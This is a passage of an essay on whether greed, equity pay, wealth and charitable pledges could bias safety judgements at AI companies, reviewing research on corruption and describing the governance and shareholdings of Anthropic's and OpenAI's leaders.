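In another of their studies, 302 Americans imagined finding a rich person's wallet with $50 in it. Greedier people were more likely to say they would keep the cash, partly because they found the money more desirable and, to a smaller extent, because they would have needed more willpower to return it. This result fits the second premise closely, but asking people how much they would like to keep the money is not very different from asking whether they would keep it.

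Greed may weaken restraint as well as increase temptation. In *Dispositional greed and moral emotions*, Blijlevens and Zeelenberg found that greedier people in a sample of 397 were less prone to guilt. That would matter for safety judgements, because guilt may be the only restraint on someone who can slant a report undetected.

The correlations give a rough idea of how much promotion for output could increase misconduct. People in the top 1% for output would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If greed correlated with output at 0.07, as it did with household income, this group would be about 0.19 standard deviations greedier than average. Multiplying that by 0.28 gives an inclination to misconduct about 0.05 standard deviations above average. If 5% of the general population would commit some offence, about 5.6% of the promoted group would.

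The true correlation between greed and output may be higher among people who compete to lead an industry. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the share who commit the offence from 5.6% to 7.8%. That difference might be noticeable in an industry with thousands of senior staff, but more than nine in ten of them would still not offend. The calculation also assumes that greed is the only relevant difference between successful people and others.

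### Teenage rule-breakers who founded companies

Economists have found a more direct link between rule-breaking and success in business. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) used a survey that followed 12,686 Americans from 1979, when they were aged 15 to 22. In 1980, participants answered 20 questions about activities such as shoplifting, fighting, drug use and gambling, and about trouble with the police. The study then looked at who later owned an incorporated business. It treated these owners as entrepreneurs because incorporation limits what an owner can lose, which is most useful for large and risky ventures.

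The future owners had scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on rule-breaking than future salaried workers and were twice as likely to say they had taken something by force. Rule-breaking was most closely linked to founding a company among people with high aptitude test scores, and people with both traits also gained more income when they became owners. In the paper's example of someone moderately above average on both, the combination raised the odds of owning an incorporated business by 6.6%.

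This is some evidence that business rewards a trait that could also lead to misconduct. But the two groups overlap a great deal. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen owner would outscore a randomly chosen employee only 56% of the time. An extra $100,000 of family income in 1979 also raised the odds by more than 55%. The median business had only two employees.

Levine and Rubinstein studied ownership and earnings, so their results can't show whether the former rule-breakers later cheated customers or investors. Some of the acts in the survey, such as gambling, don't betray anyone's trust. The paper quotes Steve Wozniak, who hacked telephone systems before he co-founded Apple, as believing that misbehaviour is strongly linked to creative thought. But the survey also covered taking something by force, which has a victim, so it measured more than independence of mind.

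Willingness to break rules could make safety judgements more reliable. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected refusing to cost him most of his wealth. Taking a warning to the board over a manager's objections also requires defying authority, and an employee who always follows instructions might keep quiet.

### Missing a target

Targets can make people dishonest even if they are no greedier than anyone else. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma tested this in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004). Participants made words out of sets of letters and reported their own scores. Some had a specific target, with or without a payment for reaching it, while others only had to do their best. Those who missed a target were more likely to overstate their scores than those without one, even when no money depended on it. The effect was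 strongest among people who fell just short.

The researchers decided who received a target, so differences in character between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The part about people who narrowly missed a target is less certain, because the researchers did not choose who those people would be. Cheating at word puzzles also harms hardly anyone, and people may be more honest when a false report could lead to deaths.

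The experiment suggests that an AI company could get misleading safety reports even if it paid everyone a fixed salary. A team that has promised a model by the end of the quarter has a target, whether or not its members own shares. The temptation to misreport may be greatest when only one test result is holding up the launch, much as it was for participants who were one word short of their target.

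### Equity pay and accounting fraud

Accounting offers a test with much more money at stake. Companies have to estimate some of their profits, for example by predicting how many customers will never pay. A chief executive who wants to raise the share price can choose optimistic estimates. *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) found that companies manipulated their profits this way more when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. In years when such estimates added a lot to reported profits, chief executives exercised unusually large numbers of share options, and they and other insiders sold many shares.

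The timing of the sales suggests that some executives profited while the estimates kept the share price high. It doesn't prove that they planned to, because executives may also sell for ordinary reasons after a good year.

Bergstresser and Philippon measured each chief executive's incentive as the gain from a 1% rise in the share price, divided by the sum of that gain and the year's salary and bonus. Amodei's Anthropic shares were worth about $28.7 billion at their record price in December 2026, so a 1% rise would have added about $287 million. If his salary and bonus came to $10 million, he would score 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Altman would score close to zero.

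Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker reached a different conclusion in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010). They looked at more serious failures, such as accounts that a company later had to correct and cases brought by regulators. They compared similar companies whose chief executives had stronger or weaker equity incentives. Irregularities were no more common where the incentives were stronger, and there was some evidence that they were less common.

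An invented example shows why it matters to compare similar companies. Suppose that equity has no effect on honesty, but fast-growing companies have more irregularities and also pay more in equity:

| | Irregularities with strong equity incentives | Irregularities with weak equity incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing companies | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Mature companies | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
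| All companies | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that equity more than doubles the rate of irregularities. The link between stock options and product recalls may be misleading for the same reason. Matching similar companies reduces this problem but can't account for differences researchers can't observe.

Both accounting studies could still be right, because they measured different kinds of conduct. Optimistic estimates are often legal and hard to prove wrong, while a serious irregularity can end an executive's career and wipe out much of the value of their shares. A large shareholding could therefore encourage an executive to make optimistic estimates but discourage outright fraud.

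Safety judgements at AI companies usually resemble accounting estimates more than forged accounts. When Anthropic decides whether AI has doubled the pace of its research, for example, it has to choose within the range the evidence allows. Bergstresser and Philippon's result is therefore more relevant here, although Armstrong and colleagues made the more careful comparison. Together, the studies give more reason to worry that equity leads AI executives to shade uncertain judgements than to invent test results.

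### Shared motives and shared incentives

The accounting and puzzle studies point to an explanation that doesn't depend on bad character. A shared motive is a desire that makes a person both productive and corruptible, wherever they work. A shared incentive exists when a job pays for good work and false reassurance in the same way, whoever holds it. AI companies could have either problem or both.

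*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes a hypothetical engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but thinks their own choices barely affect the odds. If they refuse a job at OpenAI, the company will carry on without them, but if they accept, they get a salary of six or seven figures, interesting work and the respect of important people. The engineer need not be unusually greedy to accept, and an equally worried replacement would face the same incentives.

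The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is a shared motive, a company needs to choose its leaders differently or give each of them less power. Taking away their shares might only lead them to seek status instead. If the problem is a shared incentive, replacing the leaders would achieve little, because their successors would face the same temptations. The company would have to change what the job rewards and how likely someone is to discover a false report.

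Comparing the same people under different arrangements is a good way to separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of a person's greed. The clearest case is Gujarat's pollution auditors, where the same firms reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. In the bribery game, however, students who faced identical offers behaved differently depending on how greedy they were. Both effects therefore seem real, but the effect of the arrangement looks larger.

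Suppose that a third of a group of assessors are greedy and misreport 20% of the time, while the rest misreport 10% of the time. Then 13.3% of the group's reports are false. Replacing every greedy assessor with one who isn't greedy would lower the figure to 10%. Keeping them all and cutting false reports by 80%, as the reforms in Gujarat did, would lower it to 2.7%. The doubled rate for greedy assessors is an assumption, and a fairly high one given the modest correlations in the surveys.

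Gujarat's reforms worked partly because an engineer could return to a factory and repeat a reading. Nobody can check a forecast of how fast AI will improve, or a decision about how much danger to accept, in this way. Dishonesty in these judgements is unlikely to be exposed, so the character of the people making them matters more.

AI leaders also have more control over their own rules than Baumol's Romans did. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety frameworks, so a leader with a strong desire for money or power could weaken the rules instead of breaking them. A company that pays mostly in shares may also attract leaders who care more about money.

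Screening candidates for greed would be difficult, because the questionnaires work only if people answer honestly, and an applicant for a powerful job has good reason not to agree that "more is better". A board would probably learn more from how a candidate behaved in an earlier job where they could have gained by cheating and nobody was likely to notice, but it would have to find someone who knew what the candidate did.

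## Whether wealth protects against corruption

A board that can't tell whether a candidate is greedy might look for someone who is already rich. An extra $100,000 could change the life of an engineer with debts, but a billionaire would hardly notice it and so should be much harder to bribe. By this argument, the great wealth of AI companies' leaders makes their safety judgements more trustworthy.

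The argument relies on diminishing returns, the idea that each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, which makes equal percentage gains equally satisfying. A payment of $100,000 adds 10% to the wealth of someone with $1 million. Someone with $30 billion would need $3 billion to get the same benefit, and hardly anyone can offer a bribe of that size.

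A wealthy founder is no harder to sway with a rising share price than a small shareholder is, because the temptation grows in proportion to the fortune. If a release raises the price by 10%, a shareholder whose only wealth is $1 million in the company gains $100,000, and a founder whose only wealth is $30 billion in the company gains $3 billion.

### Altman's "enough money"

Altman has made the argument about himself. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reports that he told a conference he did not mind having no shares because he already had "enough money". He had originally gone without a stake so that most of OpenAI's board would be independent of the company.

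Altman did have a small indirect interest in OpenAI. In 2023 he described it as an "immaterial" fraction of an early investment by Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run. In May 2026 he confirmed in court that he still had an interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). An interest that was immaterial in 2023 may be material now. For example, a 0.01% holding would have been worth $2.7 million when OpenAI was worth $27 billion, and would be worth $100 million at a valuation of $1 trillion.

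Altman also testified that he had given $3.75 million to OpenAI's nonprofit when it started, and had later given early employees "a multiple of that" in his own equity interests. He had a reason to seem generous, since Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves. But he was under oath, and Musk's lawyers could have challenged a false claim about large gifts.

If his account is accurate, Altman, who makes OpenAI's final release decisions, gains much less from a higher share price than Brockman or Sutskever does. He is therefore a better example of someone without a large stake than of someone whose wealth protects him from being influenced by one. Brockman is also rich, but nearly $30 billion of his wealth depends on OpenAI.

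### What a fall in the share price costs

Whether wealth protects someone depends on how quickly money loses its value to them and on how much of their wealth lies outside the company. The table shows what four invented people would lose if the company's share price halved:

| Person | Wealth elsewhere | Shares in the company | Loss if satisfaction follows log(wealth) | Loss if satisfaction follows −1/wealth (adviser = 1) |
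|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | $10 million | $1 million | 0.047 | 1 |
| Founder | None | $30 billion | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| Employee | $100,000 | $2 million | 0.647 | 100 |
| Outside billionaire | $30 billion | $1 million | 0.00002 | Almost 0 |

The adviser's wealth falls from $11 million to $10.5 million, so the loss of satisfaction is the natural logarithm of 11/10.5, or 0.047. The founder's wealth falls from $30 billion to $15 billion, so the loss is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. Although the founder is about 2,700 times as rich as the adviser, the founder loses about 15 times as much satisfaction.

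The last column uses the −1/wealth curve, on which the value of a further dollar falls faster as wealth grows. Each doubling of wealth cuts that value to a quarter, compared with half on the logarithmic curve. The founder's loss is then about 130 times smaller than the adviser's, which is consistent with the wealth argument. The two losses would be equal if each doubling cut the value of a further dollar by about 61%.

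Nobody knows how much the value of extra money declines for billionaires as they get richer. The economist Erik Lindqvist says in *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, that people who won large prizes were more content with their lives than other players more than a decade later. Extra money therefore seems to still matter to people who are not poor. But winning a few hundred thousand dollars is very different from going from $15 billion to $30 billion.

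Altman's phrase suggests a third curve, on which satisfaction stops rising once a person has enough. On this curve, the amount someone holds outside the company is decisive. Each of Anthropic's founders took about $280 million out of the company in the November share offering. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's chair, had also taken part in share sales in June 2025 and April 2026. A founder for whom $100 million is enough would still have enough if the remaining shares became worthless, and would have no financial reason to hurry a release.

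On the logarithmic curve, the same sale makes almost no difference. If the share price halved, a founder with $280 million in cash and $28.7 billion in shares would lose 0.68 units, compared with 0.69 for a founder who had sold nothing. The sale therefore protects founders who want security but not those who would mind losing half their fortune.

Wealth clearly protects the outside billionaire, who has almost nothing to lose on any of the curves. Anthropic's outside directors come closest to this position because their stakes are small, but they normally take no part in release decisions.

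The employee is exposed on both curves in the table because nearly all of their modest wealth is in the company. Savings outside the company would reduce this exposure. Someone with $10 million in the bank can refuse to sign a misleading report and live comfortably without the job, while someone with a mortgage and unvested shares may feel unable to refuse. The argument that wealth protects against corruption is therefore stronger for the staff who test models than for the founders who decide whether to release them.

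### Better pay for officials

Governments have tried to reduce corruption by paying officials more. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, lists Argentina, Georgia, Ghana, Peru and Singapore among the countries that have done so, and calls the evidence on such reforms mixed.

Gary Becker and George Stigler set out the classic case for paying officials more in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Officials who earn more than they could elsewhere lose more if they are dismissed. Suppose the job is worth $50,000 more than the official's next best option, and taking a bribe carries a 10% chance of dismissal. The expected loss from taking the bribe is $5,000, before counting the bribe itself, so a purely selfish official would refuse $4,000 and accept $6,000. If the gap were $100,000, the official would refuse anything below $10,000.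 If there were no chance of dismissal, higher pay would make no difference.

This theory is about fear of losing a good job, which is different from having enough money, so it gives little reason to trust a founder who can't easily lose their position, however rich they are.

Caroline Van Rijckeghem and Beatrice Weder compared developing countries in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (2001). Countries that paid civil servants better had less corruption, but pay would have to rise a great deal for higher pay alone to end it. Countries that pay well may also have better courts or a freer press, so the comparison can't show that pay was the cause. Reviewers disagree about how strong the link is. *Money matters* groups this study with others that found weak correlations or none, and describes the overall evidence as "surprisingly weak".

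In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (2003), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown. Officials' pay made no difference at first, when checks were strictest, but better-paid officials got lower prices later, when checks were at an intermediate level. This fits Becker and Stigler's theory that pay matters when detection is possible but not nearly certain, because better-paid officials have more to lose if they are caught.

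The best evidence in favour of higher pay comes from local politicians in Europe. *Revisiting the Link between Politicians’ Salaries and Corruption* (Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani, 2026) uses rules in 11 European Union countries that give mayors a higher salary once a town's population passes a threshold. Towns just above and just below a threshold should be alike in most other ways. On average, the mayor's pay rose by about 15% at the threshold, from roughly €2,650 to €3,050 a month, adjusted for price differences.

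The study scored more than 2.4 million public contracts for signs of corruption, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline for offers. At thresholds where only the salary changed, the score fell by about two-thirds, from 0.12 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that estimate is based on only 165 towns. The score fell by about 20% in a larger sample that included thresholds where one or two other policies also changed, and by about 5% across all thresholds. The effect was larger where the pay rise was larger and in regions with more corruption, which makes coincidence less likely.

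A single bidder is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that anyone took a bribe. Klasnja and colleagues also note that better pay can work by attracting better candidates, in which case it would change who becomes mayor without making any particular mayor more honest.

### The police in Ghana

Ghana doubled the salaries of its police in July 2010, partly to stop officers from demanding bribes on the roads. *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2016) found that the raise had the opposite effect. Long-distance truck drivers recorded every stop on the route between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Their papers were in order, so the police had no obvious reason to fine them. The drivers reported about 45,000 occasions on which an official could have taken a bribe.

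Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the Ghanaian police, whose salaries doubled, with Ghanaian customs officers and officials in Burkina Faso, whose salaries did not. After the pay rise, the police spent 19% longer trying to get a bribe, and the average bribe at each stop rose by about 25%, or $0.25. Drivers paid nothing at 19% of police stops, up from 10%, but they still paid the police more in total.

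The two economists think the raise increased the income officers felt they should have. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that higher salaries had made policemen "more important" people, so they needed high incomes and asked for bigger bribes. If AI founders also come to expect more as they get richer, they may never feel they have enough. All seven Anthropic founders became billionaires less than two years before the share offering, so they have had little time to get used to their wealth.

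The explanation is plausible, but the bribe records can't confirm it because they show only what officers took, not what they wanted. Senior officers may also have demanded a larger share of the takings. Something else that affected only the Ghanaian police could have changed at about the same time.

We can learn little from the mayors and police officers about a person with $30 billion, who doesn't depend on a salary. Their raises also differed from equity. A mayor on €3,050 a month earns the same salary whichever firm wins a contract, while a founder's shares may gain or lose value because of the founder's own safety judgement. Even the encouraging European result therefore supports good salaries rather than large shareholdings.

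### Lottery winners and crime

A pay rise gives officials more money and more to lose if they are dismissed. A lottery prize gives people money without changing their job, so it is a better test of whether wealth by itself makes people more law-abiding.

American men in the poorest tenth of the population are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as those in the richest tenth. In Sweden, the poorest tenth of men are 20 times as likely. These gaps suggest that wealth protects against corruption, but they may have other causes, since poor and rich people also differ in many other ways, such as education and upbringing.

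*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) separates wealth from these differences by matching Swedish lottery players to criminal convictions and American winners to prison records. The Swedish analysis compared players who had the same chance of winning each amount. Of the Swedish players, 3.77% were convicted of a crime within seven years. Winning $100,000 was estimated to raise this rate by 0.19 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The results rule out a reduction of more than 0.11 points.

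Results from more than two million Americans were similar. Winning $100,000 was estimated to raise the chance of imprisonment by 0.04 percentage points, which was again not clearly different from zero. To check whether Swedish winners had escaped conviction by hiring better lawyers, Cesarini and colleagues also looked at whether winning changed the chance of being suspected of a crime by the police, and found no clear effect.

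Crimes for economic gain are closer to corruption than most of the others, and winning had no clear effect on them, though this estimate is less precise. About 0.95% of players were convicted of such a crime, and the margin of error allows for a $100,000 prize reducing that by up to about 0.13 percentage points, to 0.82%. The study could therefore have missed a modest protective effect of wealth, but a very large one is unlikely.

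Economic theory doesn't clearly predict whether wealth makes people less corrupt. Prison may be worse for people who have a comfortable life to lose, which should make the rich more careful. But people may become more willing to take risks as they get richer, because they can more easily absorb a loss. An executive with $280 million in cash can similarly afford to gamble with the rest of their shares.

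The study covers very few people with great fortunes. Only 20 of the Swedish prizes exceeded $1 million, and the main American analysis did not count amounts above that. Most winners also did not hold positions in which they could profit from a false safety report. The results still weaken the general claim that people behave badly because they lack money and would stop if they had more.

Taken with the research on pay, these studies suggest that the threat of losing a good position protects against corruption more than wealth does. This is tentative, because the studies looked at different people and offences. But it would explain why better pay helped in Europe and Buenos Aires, where officials had something to lose. It would also explain why better pay failed on Ghana's roads, if the police there ran little risk of dismissal. AI founders have a lot of wealth and very secure positions.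 Anthropic's founders, for example, control a majority of the votes on ordinary matters.

### Whether rich people cheat more

Some psychologists have argued that wealth makes people less ethical. In *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies, most of them in California. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and pedestrians. People who considered themselves upper class were more likely to lie about their score in a dice game to win a prize. Participants who had been led to feel that they ranked high in society took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

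The studies attracted a lot of attention, but better tests have suggested the opposite. An expensive car is a poor measure of wealth, and few of the participants can have been very rich. For *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop chose households in a Dutch city by the value of their homes. They delivered other people's letters to these households, as if by mistake, and counted how many were returned. Rich households returned substantially more than poor ones.

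The same experiment gives some support to the idea that the rich are harder to tempt. Some of the envelopes visibly contained cash, while others held money that only the addressee could claim. In an earlier paper, from 2017, the three economists concluded that the rich returned more letters mainly because they needed the cash less. The rich and the poor had similar attitudes towards other people once the economists allowed for the pressures of poverty and the lower value of money to the rich.

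Elisabeth Gsottbauer and colleagues tested Piff's claim with more than 11,000 Germans in *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behaviour* (2022). They made some participants think about their social status, then gave everyone a task in which they could earn more by being dishonest. Participants of higher status were no less ethical than others, and thinking about their status did not make them less ethical.

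These two later studies are much stronger evidence than the original ones, and they make it unlikely that ordinary prosperity makes people dishonest. But the temptations were tiny. A rich household that returns a €20 note gives up a sum it would barely notice. None of the three studies tested what rich people do when the temptation is large relative to their wealth.

The bank chief executives who kept their shares through the 2008 crisis were already wealthy and had large sums at stake, and they still misjudged the danger. But their losses suggest error more than corruption, and wealth could protect people against corruption without protecting them against error.

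### Power, rank and being first

A person with enough money may still want other things that depend on the same decision. Altman told the 2023 conference that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, including having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. He would lose some of this if OpenAI fell behind its rivals, so he has a personal reason to avoid delays even without shares.

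Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator and was Altman's mentor, gave the *New York Times* two explanations for why Altman was working on something that would not make him richer. One was that many people do so once they have enough money. "The other is that he likes power," Graham said. Both could be true, but Graham was giving an opinion about Altman's character, not discussing any particular safety decision.

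The trial produced further evidence that wealth doesn't remove the wish for control. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk, who was already a billionaire, had insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit company within OpenAI. Musk said he needed it only in the early days, but would not commit to that in a contract. According to Altman, when the other founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, he replied that he might pass it on to his children. Musk was suing Altman, so this account may be unfair. Musk testified that he had been OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his equity should reflect that.

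Former board members testified that they had removed Altman in 2023 over "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg reports. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." The jury did not decide whether the board's complaints were fair. If they were, Altman's case shows that a leader can resist oversight even without direct equity.

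Extra money also can't satisfy a desire for rank for long, even for someone with $24 billion, because rank depends on what others have. According to Sloan, technology billionaires on Bloomberg's list of the world's 500 richest people gained $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Someone on that list whose fortune stayed the same would probably have fallen behind many of them.

The wish to be first may be even stronger, since only one company can be first to build a particular kind of AI. A founder who gave away every share might still want their company to be first.

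### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If they intend to keep only a fifth of their equity, they may seem to have much less reason to care about the share price.

On the logarithmic curve, however, the pledge doesn't change how much satisfaction a founder personally loses when the share price falls. Suppose a founder has $30 billion in shares and will keep $6 billion. If the price halves, the $6 billion also halves, to $3 billion, so the loss of satisfaction is still 0.693. On the −1/wealth curve, the loss is five times as large as it would be without the pledge, because the founder has less money left and each dollar matters more.

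The founder may also care about the charities. A 5% rise in the share price would add $5.6 billion to the total that the seven founders have promised. If charities could save a life for every $5,000, that would save more than a million people. The cost per life would rise as charities ran out of cheap opportunities, but the value of each extra dollar probably falls much more slowly when it goes to good causes than when a founder spends it on himself or herself. A generous founder could therefore want a high share price more than a selfish one who already has enough money.

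Under the pledge, most of the gain from a high price would go to other people. The founder still wants a high price, but that wish is harder to call corrupt. A generous founder should also care more about the victims of a disaster, which is a reason to be cautious. Whether the pledge makes a founder's judgement more or less reliable depends on how well they weigh a visible benefit to charity against an uncertain danger to the public.

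Charities that hope to receive the money also gain an interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. A charity that expects a large donation in shares may hesitate to criticise the company.

The founders may also give away less than they have promised. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI's new donors may act with more urgency than earlier ones, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

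Some evidence suggests that the founders are sincere. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, long before either had a fortune to give away, they discussed which charities did the most good. Amodei has also said that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Futurism reports. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so it is too early to judge them by how much they have given.

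The founders would give up money by keeping the pledge, but they would not lose control of the company. Any four of the seven can decide how to use their special voting share. According to Mint, each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the time of the offering before losing their say in that decision. A founder who gave away the full 80% would still have ten times as much stock as they need to keep that say.

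## Ways of separating money from the safety judgement

A founder who promises to give shares away later still has a reason to care about their price now. To keep money out of its safety judgements, a company would have to change how it pays the people who make those judgements, or let someone else make them.

### Paying risk assessors in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointed out that nearly everyone at AI companies received much of their pay in equity, including the staff whose job was to warn of danger. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. He proposed paying risk assessors in cash instead.

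A large developer could easily afford this. In the discussion that followed, a commenter put the yearly pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at $800,000 to $900,000, about two-thirds of it in equity. At the higher figure, replacing the equity would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 people, or $30 million for 50 assessors. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi.

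Paying assessors in cash would not remove their financial stake in shares they already own. Someone who joined Anthropic years ago may hold tens of millions of dollars in equity and be unable to sell most of it yet. The company could exchange those shares for a stake in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The fund's value would still depend partly on the AI industry, but a single model release would hardly affect it.

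Another commenter objected that owning shares makes an assessor's warning more convincing, because the assessor can tell colleagues that a delay is right even though it will cost them all money. Colleagues may also see the assessor as one of their own, whereas a separate group on different pay might seem like outsiders and be easier to ignore. Someone else replied that a company's response should depend on the size of the danger, not on the loyalty of the person who reports it. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect AI companies to work that way, and still thought they should pay assessors in cash.

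Others suggested rewarding assessors for being right. A company could pay them nothing until events proved a warning correct, and then award a large prize. But only people with another income could take the job, and an assessor who prevented a disaster could rarely prove it would otherwise have happened. A company could also issue equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would reward caution as well as progress, but someone would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether the condition had been met.

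The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to accept equity when he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. He acknowledged that equity could bias his assessments and that, even if he judged the facts correctly, his interests as a shareholder might differ from the world's. Refusing the shares would have removed much of the problem in a way outsiders could see. He weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his freedom to change careers and his family's needs. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and to reconsider as his role changed. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave.

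Carlsmith pointed out that assessors lose nothing if a company replaces their equity with the same amount of cash, but safety staff take a large pay cut if it expects them to turn down equity voluntarily (from $900,000 to $300,000 in the commenter's example). Carlsmith thought that many strong researchers care about both safety and money, and such people might then choose to work on making models more capable.

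Another Anthropic employee doubted that equity mattered much. This employee had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and could not remember thinking about the shares while doing so. Friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job seemed much stronger influences. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that affects their decisions, and research on motivated reasoning supports the critic. But the experiment with a fictional company sale also supports the employee, because advisers on a fixed fee still made estimates that favoured their clients. Paying employees in cash would therefore remove one source of bias but leave another, possibly larger one.

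Employees who plan to give their shares away also have a charitable reason to want a high price, and Anthropic's donation scheme strengthens it. According to the same employee, the company adds three shares for every one that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. For later staff, it adds one share for every one donated, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half of them would direct $20 million to charity, including the company's match. A 10% fall in the price would cost the charities $2 million and the employee $500,000. Paying assessors in cash would remove both their personal and their charitable interest in a high share price, but it would also end the donations, which Carlsmith considered a serious loss.

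The proposal also leaves out the most important people. Even if Anthropic paid every tester only in cash, two founders with about $29 billion each would still make the final judgement about risk.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic has tried to deal with that problem by giving power over its board to people who own no shares. As a public benefit corporation, it already allows its directors to consider more than profit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, from Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said ordinary directors would have had to accept such a high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, this legal permission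 doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to act in its interest.

Anthropic's trust has five seats and holds one special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees in office in October. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members would have to rely on others to judge whether a reassuring test result was sound.

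Stokel-Walker counted four of the seven directors as the trust's choices. The trust has less control over the fourth seat than over the other three, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust elects three directors, and the shareholders elect another three in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the two groups of three disagreed about stopping a release, the seventh director, whom both the trust and the founders had found acceptable, would have the deciding vote.

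The founders have a place on the committee because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but not if someone controls the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualified because of the trust's power over the board, and used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power therefore helped a founder gain a say over the trust's last nominee.

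Anthropic's trustees can't stop a release themselves. In 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that this was still true of the arrangements in the 2026 prospectus, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To block a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they chose, and those directors would have to win a board vote. The trust normally hears about a release only afterwards, so it is better placed to punish a bad decision than to prevent one.

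The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of ordinary votes, was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no such share in the first, which gave special control only to the trust. Without the founders' share, public investors would have had much more influence over the three directors whom shareholders elect. It is hard to say which group would judge safety better. Public investors would probably care more about the next quarter's results, but they can spread their money over many companies, while the founders have most of theirs in one.

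If the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the share, it is generally voted the same way as ordinary shareholders' votes, so a serious split would leave the decision to investors. The arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust keeps its power to elect directors after that.

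As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees agree. Anthropic created a class of shares that gives employees a vote on limited matters but no money. Mowshowitz explains in thezvi that an employee's share of these votes depends almost entirely on how much equity they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who will keep less of the gain. But they still have a reason to want a high share price, because it makes their donations worth more, and many of them know and admire the founders.

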